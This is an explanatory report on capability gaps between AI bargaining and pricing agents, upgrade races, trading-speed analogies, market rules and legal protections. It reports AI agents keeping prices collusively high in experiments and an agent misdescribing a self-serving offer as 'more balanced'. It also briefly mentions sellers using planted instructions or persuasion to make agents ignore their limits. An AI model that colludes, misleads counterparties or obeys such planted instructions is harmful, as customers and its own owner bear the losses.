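Mixing two models sometimes raised profits and sometimes lowered them. Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than any other model's average opening price, and markets that paired two Gemini sellers with another model tended to settle at higher prices than markets with only that other model. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. With 20 runs each, the other differences between mixed and single-model markets could be due to chance.

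The evidence on who earned more within a mixed market is firmer. When Gemini and DeepSeek sold alongside each other, Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. The lower price earned DeepSeek 87% of its share of a cartel's extra profit, against 59% for Gemini. The gap lasted because Gemini rarely retaliated. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut it, Gemini cut its price in the next round only 22% of the time.

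DeepSeek was exploiting Gemini's cooperation here, but from Lee's figures, Gemini still earned nearly 90% more than it would have if everyone had charged the competitive price, and DeepSeek earned more than twice as much. Customers paid for both gains, losing about two-thirds of what a cartel would have cost them.

The GPT sellers, which ran on OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, GPT-5-nano, did bear a loss themselves. They kept moving toward their rivals' prices without ever settling. In the market they shared with DeepSeek, they earned about 70% less than they would have under competition, while DeepSeek earned 38% more. Customers in that market were almost as well off as under competition. Most of the loss from a weak agent can therefore fall on buyers if it keeps its price high, or on its own principal if it prices erratically.

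Differences in instructions can divide the gains in the same way. When Fish and colleagues paired GPT-4 agents that had different versions of the instructions, both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less than the other and earned more. The higher-priced agent charged somewhat less than it had against a copy of itself, so it didn't simply let its rival take the customers.

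Other research also suggests that differences between sellers don't reliably protect buyers. In *Institutional AI* (2026), models chose how much to sell instead of what to charge. According to Lee, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as matched pairs. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) studied simpler learning algorithms and found that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion.

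None of these experiments was designed to test older language models against newer ones. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 separately, and Lee chose models by company and cost. Lee's Gemini model was newer than the Claude model it faced, but Claude earned slightly more in six of their 20 runs and the two tied in the other 14. In these tests, an agent's opening price and its response to undercutting are better explanations of who gained than the agent's age.

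The buyers in these experiments were demand formulas, so they couldn't bargain or be tricked. Real buyers may use agents with weaknesses, such as the strong preference for the first offer seen in Microsoft's simulated market. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) on sellers and platforms that both learn to exploit such biases. Their strategies can reinforce each other and harm consumers without any agreement.

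## The pressure to upgrade

An owner who loses money to newer agents can buy one too. But if the other side also upgrades, the advantage disappears and both owners have paid for an upgrade. Suppose two firms trade with each other through agents of equal strength. Upgrading costs a firm 3 and shifts 5 of the surplus to it from the other firm. Each cell shows the change in the first firm's profit, then the second's.

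| | Second firm keeps its old agent | Second firm upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps its old agent | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| First firm upgrades | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

A firm is 2 better off if it upgrades, whatever the other firm does. So both upgrade, and each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had. The firms could promise each other to keep their old agents, but each would gain by breaking the promise, and neither can easily check which model the other is running. When the next generation comes out, they face the same choice. After four generations, each firm has spent 12 and the surplus is divided as it was at the start.

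Part of this spending is a transfer to the AI company. If an upgrade costs the company 1 to provide, the company keeps the other 2 as profit, and society loses only 1 per upgrade.

### When better agents find better deals

In the first table, an upgrade only moves money from one side to the other. A better agent may also find deals that the old one would have missed, as stronger models did in the games Zhang and colleagues ran. Suppose each upgrade still costs 3 and shifts 5, but also creates some new value that the two firms share equally.

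| New value from each upgrade | If one firm upgrades | If both upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |
| 2 | 3, −4 | −1, −1 |
| 4 | 4, −3 | 1, 1 |

Both firms upgrade in all three cases, but only in the last are they better off for it. If *v* is the new value, *c* the cost and *t* the amount shifted, an upgrade raises the firms' combined profit when

*v* > *c*

but a firm will pay for it when

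*v*/2 + *t* > *c*

The two conditions can also differ in the other direction. If an upgrade costs 3, creates 4 and shifts only 0.5, the firms together would gain 1, but the firm that upgrades would get back only 2.5. Neither firm upgrades, although both would be better off if both did. This is most likely where better agents mainly help buyers and sellers find each other.

These sums include only the two firms. If two rival shops upgrade their pricing agents and both then charge more, their extra profit comes from customers, whose losses should count in the total for society.

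### Investing in speed

*Equilibrium Fast Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015) studies a financial market in which upgrading to a fast connection both creates value and takes it from others. The connection helps a firm find good prices when trading is spread over many venues. It also lets the firm see market information before slower firms do, and slower firms lose money when they trade with the fast one. Each firm ignores this harm when deciding whether to invest, so firms as a group invest too much.

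An earlier version, *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (2011), gives a numerical example of how large the harm can be. An asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 99 or 101. Each firm values it at 0.9 more or 0.9 less than that for reasons of its own, such as taxes or risks it already carries. A fast firm knows how the asset will turn out and always finds a trading partner, while a slow firm doesn't know and finds one 90% of the time.

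If every firm is slow, they trade at 100 and gain 0.9 each time they find a partner, which averages 0.81 per market. A lone fast firm gains 1 on average, because it buys at 100 when the asset is worth 101 and sells at 100 when it is worth 99. But if every firm is fast, an order to buy always means good news, so the price of buying rises to 101. A firm then buys only when the news is good and it also wants the asset for its own reasons, and sells only when the news is bad and it also has its own reasons to sell. One or the other happens half the time, for an average gain of 0.45. A slow firm can't trade, since it would have to pay 101 for something it values at 100.9 at most.

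The next table shows what a firm earns from ten such markets if speed costs 2.

| | This firm stays slow | This firm becomes fast |
|---|---|---|
| All others are slow | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| All others are fast | 0 | 2.5 |

Each firm does best by doing what it expects the others to do. Each earns 8.1 if they all expect one another to stay slow, but only 2.5 if they all expect one another to invest. In a later draft, Biais and colleagues describe "investment waves", in which firms buy speed just to keep up.

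A fall in the cost of speed can start such a wave. If it falls to 1.5, the only firm to become fast earns 8.5, so a firm will invest even if it expects no others to. If the others follow, it earns 3.

Speed is more useful to everyone when slow firms have trouble finding partners. If slow firms found one only 30% of the time, each firm would average 0.27 per market when all were slow and 0.45 when all were fast. They would all be better off fast as long as speed cost less than 0.18 per market. Biais and colleagues prove that the best amount of investment in their model is zero whenever slow firms find a partner more than half the time.

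Other economists are less worried. *Trading Speed Competition* examines traders who post offers and traders who accept them, both of whom pay to monitor the market faster. When one side speeds up, the other side also becomes more likely to complete a trade. Under the common assumption that each extra trade is worth the same, this benefit mostly outweighs the harm from the arms race. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much new trade results from speed, which is *v* in the formula above.

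### Shorter opportunities, same profit

One of the best-documented such races involves two investments that follow the same 500 American shares: a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in and around New York. Their prices move together over longer periods, but they are barely correlated over a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). When the futures price rises first, a fast trader can sell futures and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up.

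Cramton and colleagues measured these opportunities from 2005 to 2011. According to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, the median duration fell from 97 milliseconds to 7 over that period, but the profit from each opportunity stayed about the same. A program that needed 50 milliseconds to react would have been fast enough for most opportunities in 2005 but too slow for most in 2011.

This is what the sniping model predicts, since speed affects who wins the prize but not how large it is.

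Meanwhile, the equipment kept getting more expensive. In 2010 the company Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round-trip time for a message from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Signals travel faster through air than through glass, and within a few years microwave links had brought the time below 9 milliseconds, which left traders who had paid to use the cable slower than those using microwave.

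### What a better agent costs

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic's best generally available model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026. It costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The previous version cost $10 and $50. A "fast mode" writes up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price. Even after the cut, Fable costs twice as much as Opus, Anthropic's next tier down, according to Vonk (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*.

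Suppose an agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 in the course of a negotiation.

| Model | Cost of the negotiation |
|---|---|
| Opus | 12 cents |
| Fable 5.2 | 24 cents |
| Fable 5.1, at its old price | 30 cents |
| Fable 5.2 in fast mode | 48 cents |

In Project Deal, having the stronger model was worth roughly $2.50 per item. That figure doesn't measure the gain from upgrading from Opus to Fable, but a price 12 cents better would pay for that upgrade. With costs this low, most owners who know about the difference have good reason to upgrade.

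Low costs also make the race less wasteful. If an upgrade costs 12 cents and shifts $2.50 from one side to the other, both sides buy it and each ends up 12 cents worse off. Both sides can also usually rent a new model on the day it comes out, whereas the fastest trading firm may keep its lead until a rival builds something better.

But owners can also spend more on the same model, by letting it plan for longer or running many copies. A seller who hopes to get $95 instead of $80 for the machine part could rehearse the negotiation 50 times, at a cost of $12, and still be $3 better off if it worked. If the buyer did the same, the two would spend $24 to divide a surplus of $40. Whether owners spend that much depends on how much the extra effort helps. Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reliably lead to better bargains, so there may be little point in 50 rehearsals.

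### Falling prices and the price of being best

An owner who can't afford the best model today may be able to afford an equally good one next year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

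The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after AI first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. An owner who waits a few months therefore avoids most of the extra charge, but has a weaker agent than early buyers in the meantime.

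None of the five tests measures bargaining. The cost of solving game-based puzzles fell 7- to 10-fold a year, more slowly than average. The measurements in Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), start in 2023, though Roodman and Bye cite coarser evidence of a similar rate since late 2021. A reader pointed out in a comment on their article that finished work costs more than the model's thinking, since someone has to pay for retries, checks and human approval. Those costs probably fall much more slowly, and they make up most of the bill for an agent that signs supply contracts.

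Owners can also catch up without renting a model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics card that year were a year or less behind the leading ones. An owner who replaces a three-year-old agent with one of these could close most of the gap in general ability, though not necessarily in bargaining.

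How much this helps depends on why the old agent was losing. GPT-3.5 sold too cheaply to nearly every buyer that Zhu and colleagues tested. An owner with that problem needs only a competent replacement, which gets cheaper every year. But sometimes rewards depend on rank, as they did for Swedish trading firms. If the fastest or cleverest agent gets the entire reward, last year's best model may earn nothing, however cheap it is.

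The price of the best model has fallen more slowly than the cost of a fixed level of performance. Fable's price fell 20% in the two months between versions 5.1 and 5.2. At the average rate that Roodman and Bye found, a fixed level of performance would have become about 35% cheaper in that time. One price cut doesn't establish a trend, but a company has little reason to sell its newest model cheaply while customers will pay to be ahead.

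### Who cannot easily upgrade

The price of tokens matters less to a small firm than costs that stay the same however much it trades. Suppose it costs $5,000 to test a new purchasing agent and connect it to the firm's systems, and the new agent saves $2.50 per purchase. The upgrade pays for a firm that makes more than 2,000 purchases before the next one. Biais and colleagues have the same rule for trading firms. A firm active in *n* markets invests only if

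*n* ≥ *C*/(*φ* − *ψ*)

where *C* is the cost of becoming fast, and *φ* and *ψ* are a fast and a slow firm's profit per market. In their model, large firms become fast while small ones stay slow and lose money to them, or stop trading altogether.

Small firms may fare better with AI agents than this suggests, because a software company can test a new model once and pass it on to thousands of customers. But those customers then depend on the software company's judgment and timing, and many would have identical agents, so a rival could study all of them by studying one.

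Some owners can't buy the model they want at any price. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and only authorised organisations can use it, as Gangwar (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. The missing safeguards concern cybersecurity and biology, so the restriction probably makes little difference to an agent buying office supplies. Gangwar also notes that government directives led Anthropic to pull earlier models in the two lines. An owner who had built an agent on one of them would have had to go back to a weaker model, while rivals using another company's models could keep theirs.

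### Upgrading in haste

Pressure to keep up can lead an owner to install a new agent before checking it properly. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that if exchanges filled orders in batches, trading firms would no longer have a reason to sacrifice reliable code for speed. Knight Capital's $460 million loss began with an update that one server didn't receive.

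The risk grows as releases come closer together. Vonk counts two months between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. A firm that spends a month testing would use half of that time, and a rival that skips the tests would have the better agent for twice as long.

Suppose upgrading a month earlier is worth $10,000 to a firm, and a serious fault in an untested agent would cost it $2 million. Skipping the tests pays only if the chance of such a fault is below 0.5%, and a firm can hardly estimate so small a probability without testing. If its rivals skip their tests too, the $10,000 advantage disappears, but all the firms still face the risk of a fault.

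An owner in a hurry may also choose a newer model that is easier to cheat than the old one, like the two small models in Microsoft's simulated market.

### Owners who don't notice

The analysis so far assumes that owners know how much they lose by using old agents. In Project Deal, though, people with the weaker model rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Satisfied owners feel no pressure to upgrade, which changes the outcome in the first payoff table. If a company tracks its agent's results but its customer doesn't, only the company upgrades. The company then repeatedly gains 2 while the customer loses 5, because nothing prompts the customer to respond.

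If neither side notices, neither spends anything and they avoid the race. This seems more likely between two households than between a household and a large company. A company that makes 10,000 similar deals a year can give half of them to a new agent and compare the prices, but a household that buys one car every eight years has too few deals to compare.

When Anthropic asked participants in Project Deal whether they would pay for a similar agent, 46% said yes. The participants hadn't yet learned that the four markets used different models, so their answers show interest in having an agent rather than in a better one. They also worked for an AI company and had just taken part in an experiment that many of them enjoyed. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the full survey.

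Pressure can also come from companies that sell agents. They gain from telling customers that they are losing to newer models, whether or not this is true. When providers retire old models, even owners who never noticed a problem have to upgrade.

### Unequal access to agents

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if these differences persist across a whole society. It distinguishes inequality in whether people can use an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many they can run. Quality includes an agent's reasoning, speed and reliability, its access to tools and data, and its manner, since an aggressive agent may bargain well but serve customers badly.

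Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. A person with a better computer still had to do the work, whereas a person with a thousand agents is more like an employer with a large staff. Agents also compete directly. A household's faster washing machine doesn't harm its neighbours, but a better buying agent can take money from the person on the other side of the deal.

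They expect broad access to basic agents, with the largest gaps in access for the most valuable uses. Premium tiers offer better reasoning or faster responses, and individuals and small organisations may not be able to afford large numbers of agents. Several limited agents may outperform one advanced agent if they work in different ways, but adding more brings little benefit if they are too similar. People with few alternatives may also rely on their agents more, so a bad agent or an interrupted service would hurt them most.

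The same paper describes forces in the other direction. Cheap agents could compare prices, spot misleading offers and negotiate for people who have never had help with these tasks. If the most expensive agents perform only slightly better, a basic agent may be good enough for most purposes. At 12 or 24 cents per negotiation, token prices alone would exclude few shoppers in rich countries. Differences in data, number of deals and ability to check results are more likely to maintain the gap.

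Another objection is that inequality between agents may be no worse than the inequality people already face. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that early experiments show weaker agents losing in predictable ways. But it leaves open whether this inequality is more troubling than existing kinds, and argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. Sharp and colleagues also note that societies already tolerate large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers. They ask whether agents should be held to a stricter standard because they act on their own and at a much larger scale.

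This disagreement depends partly on what a weak agent is compared with. Suppose a tenant would pay 1,000 in rent when negotiating alone and 950 with a basic agent. If the landlord then buys a better agent and the rent settles at 980, the tenant loses 30 because of the gap between the agents but still pays 20 less than with no agents. If it settles at 1,020, the tenant would have been better off if neither side had an agent. The experiments on unequal models measure the loss from the gap between agents, since both sides always have one. Sharp and colleagues call for data on how many people at each income level use agents and on how far free agents trail premium ones, which would help show how often people with less money end up with the weaker agent.

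## Protections and the evidence for them

Upgrading protects an owner only until the other side upgrades too. Market rules, limits built into agents and the law can also reduce what a stronger agent takes. Most of these protections counter only one kind of advantage, so a rule that removes a rival's speed advantage may not help against a better negotiator.

### Auctions that make speed matter less

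A frequent batch auction collects orders for a short interval and fills them together at one price. Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $100.01 when news raises their value to $100.11. On an ordinary exchange, the fastest of five snipers buys all the shares and makes $100.

If the exchange instead holds an auction every tenth of a second, the market maker usually has time to withdraw the offer before the interval ends. If the news comes too late for that, the snipers may still get their orders in, but arriving first no longer helps. Each wants 1,000 shares and only 1,000 are for sale, so they bid the price up close to $100.11, and the market maker loses almost nothing.

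The interval between auctions must be long compared with the speed gap. If fast firms react in 1 millisecond and a slow market maker in 11, an auction every 100 milliseconds lets the fast firms act before the slow one only when news arrives between 11 and 1 milliseconds before the close, or 10% of the time. An agent that needs a full second to react would always be too late for these auctions, and would be too late about a fifth of the time if auctions ran every five seconds. When it was too late, it would depend on the snipers bidding against each other, and a single fast rival could still buy at the old price.

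Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading would be 17% cheaper without sniping. Using London data, they divided race profits, which were 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races, by the effective spread, a measure of what investors pay to trade at once, which was just over 3 basis points. They assume that competition would pass the whole saving on to investors and that nothing else would change. London kept continuous trading, so they could not check the estimate against a real switch away from it.

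### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading on March 23, 2020. Until then, it was the only large stock exchange that relied mainly on batch auctions, and by 2020 it was holding one every five seconds.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the 100 largest Taiwanese shares with similar shares in South Korea, where the pandemic began at about the same time and the government responded similarly. The main comparison leaves out February to April 2020, when prices were most erratic.

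| Measure | Change in Taiwan relative to Korea |
|---|---|
| How far prices moved against market makers after a trade | 36.4% more |
| Gap between the best buying and selling prices | 13.3% wider |
| What investors actually paid to trade at once | 5.1% more |
| What market makers kept to cover other costs and profit | 10.9% less |
| Shares available at the best prices | 3.4% fewer (weak evidence) |

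The first row fits the theory of sniping, since market makers lost more to traders who reached their quotes before the market makers could update them. But investors paid only 5.1% more, because either market makers' other costs fell or their profits did. Indriawan and colleagues suggest that continuous trading may let market makers sell unwanted shares sooner. In the less frequently traded shares, the two effects cancelled out and investors paid about the same as before.

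One objection to batching is that news takes longer to reach the price, a drawback that *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) also discusses. In Taiwan, the switch to continuous trading had no clear effect on how well prices reflected information. Some measures improved, some got worse and others didn't change.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same switch, reporting that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and spreads narrowed. Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest market makers, so it has an interest in how exchanges run their trading. Indriawan and colleagues' result is more convincing because they found wider spreads both in the raw figures and relative to Korea. The two analyses may have used different months or measures.

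Few exchanges have adopted batch auctions, perhaps because exchanges earn fees on trading volume, which rose in Taiwan after the switch to continuous trading. An exchange can therefore prefer continuous trading even if it costs investors more. Indriawan and colleagues reported in 2021 that only one US exchange operator, Cboe, had permission to run batch auctions. It planned to hold them alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges.

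### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a deliberate delay in handling orders. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so that it has time to reprice certain waiting orders before a sniper can reach them. Some other exchanges have proposed delaying only the orders that would take an existing offer, so that the trader who made the offer has time to cancel it. Aquilina and colleagues list proposals of this kind from exchanges in Chicago and London, and note that regulators have not reached a broad consensus on what to do about fast trading.

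Rain provides a rough test of slowing down snipers, because it disrupts the microwave links that some American traders use for sniping. Indriawan and colleagues cite earlier research in which trading costs fell by 2.6% during these disruptions. But they also cite two cases in which more speed lowered costs, by 2% when market makers in Sweden got better connections and by 10% after the Japanese exchange upgraded its computers. The effect seems to depend on who gets the extra speed, so slowing down snipers may help investors, while slowing down market makers may hurt them.

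A delay for takers can also let owners advertise prices and then withdraw them when they see an order coming. And a delay of 350 microseconds is too short to help an agent that needs a second to respond.

### Pauses and price bands

After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators introduced price bands for individual shares. For most large companies, trades can't take place more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The pause gives people time to notice that a program has gone wrong. It would not help an agent that overpays by 2% on every purchase, because a 2% difference is too small to trigger it.

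Pauses can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before one begins. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator suspended the rule.

Taiwan recently shortened its cooling-off periods after investors complained that they couldn't adjust their holdings while prices were falling. Analysts cited in TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity* warn that investors could now face bigger price swings. An old agent could lose money in those swings, but it could also lose money during a longer pause, which may leave it holding shares it needs to sell.

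### What carries over to haggling

When two agents haggle over one machine part, a posted price can remove the advantage of bargaining skill. A batch auction can't help them directly because there is no stream of orders to collect. Suppose a seller would get 95 from a buyer with a weak agent and 75 from one with a strong agent. If the seller has to charge everyone 85, the weak agent's owner saves 10 and the strong agent's owner pays 10 more. Buyers who can't afford the posted price lose out. Someone with a limit of 70 might have haggled the seller down to 65, but now buys nothing.

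Sealed bids can also help a weak agent when several buyers want the same item. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If three buyers would pay up to 100, 85 and 70, and each bids its limit, the first wins and pays 85. No buyer can do better by bidding anything else, so a simple agent does as well as a clever one. However, a dishonest seller who expects a bid of 100 can submit a false bid of 99 and collect 99, so someone other than the seller needs to run the auction.

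A platform could also use batching. The shopping agents in Microsoft's simulated market strongly preferred the first offer they received. If the platform held offers for ten seconds and then showed them together in random order, a quick reply would no longer win the sale. The agent might still favour whichever offer appeared first, but sellers couldn't control which one that was.

For shoppers, the closest equivalent to a trading halt is the right to cancel a purchase. In the European Union, consumers can cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days. This helps if an agent buys something absurd, but not if its owner never realizes that the price was too high. It also doesn't cover purchases between firms or between households.

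### Limits built into the agent

The simplest safeguard is a price limit that ordinary software checks after the language model has agreed to a deal. A persuasive seller may get the model to ignore its instructions, but if the limit is 100, the separate check still blocks any higher price.

Recent models still need this check. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents running on the same model bargained over a single item. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a deal that was worse than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations when it knew only its own value or cost. When it also knew whether a profitable deal was possible, the rate was 5.6%. A few lines of code could have stopped all of these deals.

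Better models and better instructions are less certain protections. In the first phase of Project Vend, employees goaded the shop agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For the second phase, Anthropic both switched to newer models and rewrote the instructions, so comparing the two phases can't show how much either change helped.

A price limit doesn't prevent bad deals within the limit, and a model that knows the limit may reveal it. A buyer can reduce this risk by giving the agent a lower figure. For example, a buyer who would pay up to 100 might tell the agent to stop at 85. If the seller's final offer is 90, the software asks the buyer, who can still accept. A planted instruction can't make the model reveal the true limit, because the model has never seen it. But each extra question takes the buyer's time, and some sellers won't wait for an answer.

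The bargaining experiments measured how often agents break their limits, but not how much an agent gains from varying its responses, stopping after a loss or leaving a suspicious negotiation. The case for these safeguards is therefore based mostly on reasoning and experience with trading software.

Varying an agent's responses makes it harder to study, but a seller can still exploit the agent if its average offer rises with the ask. The buyer's agent that always splits the difference between its opening offer of 60 and the seller's ask offers 99 when the ask is 138. If it instead moves a random 40% to 60% of the way to the ask, it still offers 99 on average, though the seller may need more practice to discover the pattern. The agent would do better to stop letting the ask determine its offer.

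Randomness is more useful for hiding a large order. A firm that needs 1,000 parts could buy 20 one day and 90 another instead of 50 every morning. It might pay more if its larger purchases fall on days when prices are high, and suppliers would probably still notice if it bought for long enough.

A loss limit stops the agent after it has lost a set amount. The two Norwegian day traders made an average of about 5,500 kroner from Timber Hill's program in each of the 72 cases that prosecutors charged. A limit of 50,000 kroner would have stopped the program after about nine cases, but only if the software had counted those losses separately from its profits on other trades. A daily limit of that size might never have stopped it. A loss limit should halt new trades rather than sell what the agent already holds, because forced selling gives predators another opportunity. Even then, a rival that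 knows the limit could try to push the agent out of the market.

An agent can protect itself by withdrawing from suspicious negotiations, but some of its suspicions will be false alarms. Suppose 2% of sellers are exploitative, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest sellers. Out of 1,000 sellers, the test would flag 18 exploitative ones and 49 honest ones, so an agent that walked away from every flagged seller would mostly be rejecting honest ones.

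Objecting may work better than leaving. Erdogan and colleagues describe a negotiation in which GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and the two reached a more even agreement. In another negotiation, a Gemini agent challenged GPT-5.1's claim that no good trade existed and got the best possible trade for the pair. These are selected examples, so they show that objections can work but not how often they do.

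Requiring human approval for large deals can prevent large individual losses. A person would probably have blocked the $2.3 million token purchase in the Peraire-Bueno case. But a $500 threshold won't catch a thousand small purchases that each cost $15 too much, and a seller that learns the threshold can split a large order into smaller ones. If the owner lowers the threshold far enough to catch everything, they have to review every purchase themselves, which removes most of the benefit of having an agent.

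### What agents should know about each other

In many of the markets that Erdogan and colleagues tested, more openness made the agents worse off as a group. This happened even though openness might be expected to protect weaker agents, since neither side would need the skill to guess the other's limits if both knew them.

The experiments tested ten models at three levels of information. At the lowest level, an agent knew only its own values or costs. At the middle level, it had rough information about the others, such as which buyer valued the item most. At the highest, it knew everyone's exact figures. In most tests, all the agents in a market ran on the same model.

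One of the markets was a double auction, in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

Suppose the buyers value the item at 100, 90 and 80, and the sellers' costs are 40, 50 and 60. If the buyers bid 95, 85 and 75 and the sellers ask 45, 55 and 65, all three pairs trade and the total gain is 120. Now suppose the traders learn each other's figures and each tries to get a better price. The buyers bid 70, 65 and 55, and the sellers ask 60, 68 and 72. Only the first pair trades, and the total gain drops to 60.

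Something similar happened in the experiment. The table gives the share of the possible gains that the agents achieved.

| Model | Agents knew only who had the higher values and costs | Agents knew the exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

With exact figures, sellers running on every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers running on all but one model offered further below what the item was worth to them. The damage was greatest where each trade could yield a large profit. The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers, but the buyers' offers no longer reached the sellers' asking prices. Opus 5.5, the more powerful of the two Claude models, lost about 30 percentage points and Sonnet 5 lost less than 2, so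 upgrading wouldn't have solved the problem.

When one buyer bargained with one seller, knowing the other side's exact limit mainly helped whoever spoke first. In the shortest version, which had two messages, one agent made an offer and the other could only accept or refuse. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer got 68.8% of the surplus with the middle level of information and 97.3% with full information. For the machine part, those shares correspond to prices of about 88 and 99. When the sellers responded instead, their share fell from 27.4% with the middle level to 0.4% with full information. With six messages and full information, GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5% if they started and 32.6% if they responded. A weak agent may therefore gain more from being allowed to reply several times than from knowing the other side's limit.

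Disclosure can also shift gains from one side to the other while reducing the total. In a third setting, two agents traded quantities of different goods. When the second agent had more room to gain at the first agent's expense, full information raised the gains of GPT-6 Sol agents in the second role by 11.1% of the maximum total gain and lowered their partners' gains by 22.5%. These second agents made more counteroffers that helped themselves but reduced the combined gain.

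Full disclosure helped in some cases. Sonnet 5 never tried to accept a losing deal once it had exact figures. When the agents had ten kinds of goods to trade instead of two, good exchanges were harder to find, and nine of the ten models did better with full information. The researchers also tested a mediator that looked for the trade with the highest total gain, which went ahead only if both sides accepted. The mediator came close to the best possible result when it had exact figures. An owner might therefore share information with a trusted mediator but hide it from the other agent.

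Most of these results come from identical models facing each other, which limits what they can show about a gap in capability. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four models in all six combinations. Full information lowered the total gains of every pair in the double auction by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. In bargaining, it helped every pair when there was little surplus to divide, but hurt the pairs that included GPT-5.1 when there was a lot.

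These experiments changed only what agents knew about values and costs, so they did not test the effect of revealing which model an agent runs on. An owner who learns that the other side has a stronger model might set a firmer limit or ask for human help. But a rival could use the same disclosure to choose which model to rent and rehearse against. In Microsoft's market, a shop that knew it was dealing with GPT-4o would have known to try planted instructions. It may be safer for a platform to record the models privately and tell each owner how their agent's prices compare with others'. Participants in Project Deal did not notice their disadvantage on their own, and such a report would show it to them without informing rivals.

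### Rules for trading and pricing software

Financial markets have the most detailed rules. Besides testing an algorithm before using it, investment firms in the European Union must set limits on prices and order sizes and be able to cancel all the algorithm's waiting orders at once. Their systems must also switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated trades, until a staff member turns it back on. Rules like these could have cut Knight Capital's losses, since its old code repeated the same mistake millions of times. The EU rules apply to investment firms trading financial products, so they do not cover an agent that buys office supplies.

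Laws against market manipulation also mostly concern financial markets, so outside those markets an owner has to rely on contract law. Norway's Supreme Court acquitted Timber Hill's opponents even though their trades fitted the wording of one of these laws.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it. The act also protects people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's software. If a shopper types 100 instead of 10 and the website offers no chance to correct it, the shopper can cancel by acting promptly and giving up the goods. But this protection covers errors made by a person, so a shopper whose agent orders 100 by mistake may have to rely on older and less generous rules about mistakes in contracts.

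The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* shows how hard those rules can be to apply. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led its software to accept trades at about 250 times the market price. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed a fallback price for when its software couldn't see enough orders, and the software sold at that price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled four to one that it had no right to cancel them. The majority judged whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake by what its programmer knew when writing the program, not by what the firm could have seen when the trades took place.

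By that reasoning, an owner who builds an agent to look for other agents' errors is in a weaker legal position than one whose agent finds an error by chance. The test is harder to apply to a language model because nobody writes down its bargaining strategy in advance.

Recent laws on pricing algorithms address other harms. New York requires a shop that uses a customer's personal data to set a price to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." This notice could warn a household that a seller has estimated how much the household will pay. Since January 2026, California has banned companies from pressuring others to follow the prices that a shared algorithm recommends. Neither law prevents a seller's agent from bargaining better, and the California law would not apply to two language models that keep prices high by watching each other's listings.

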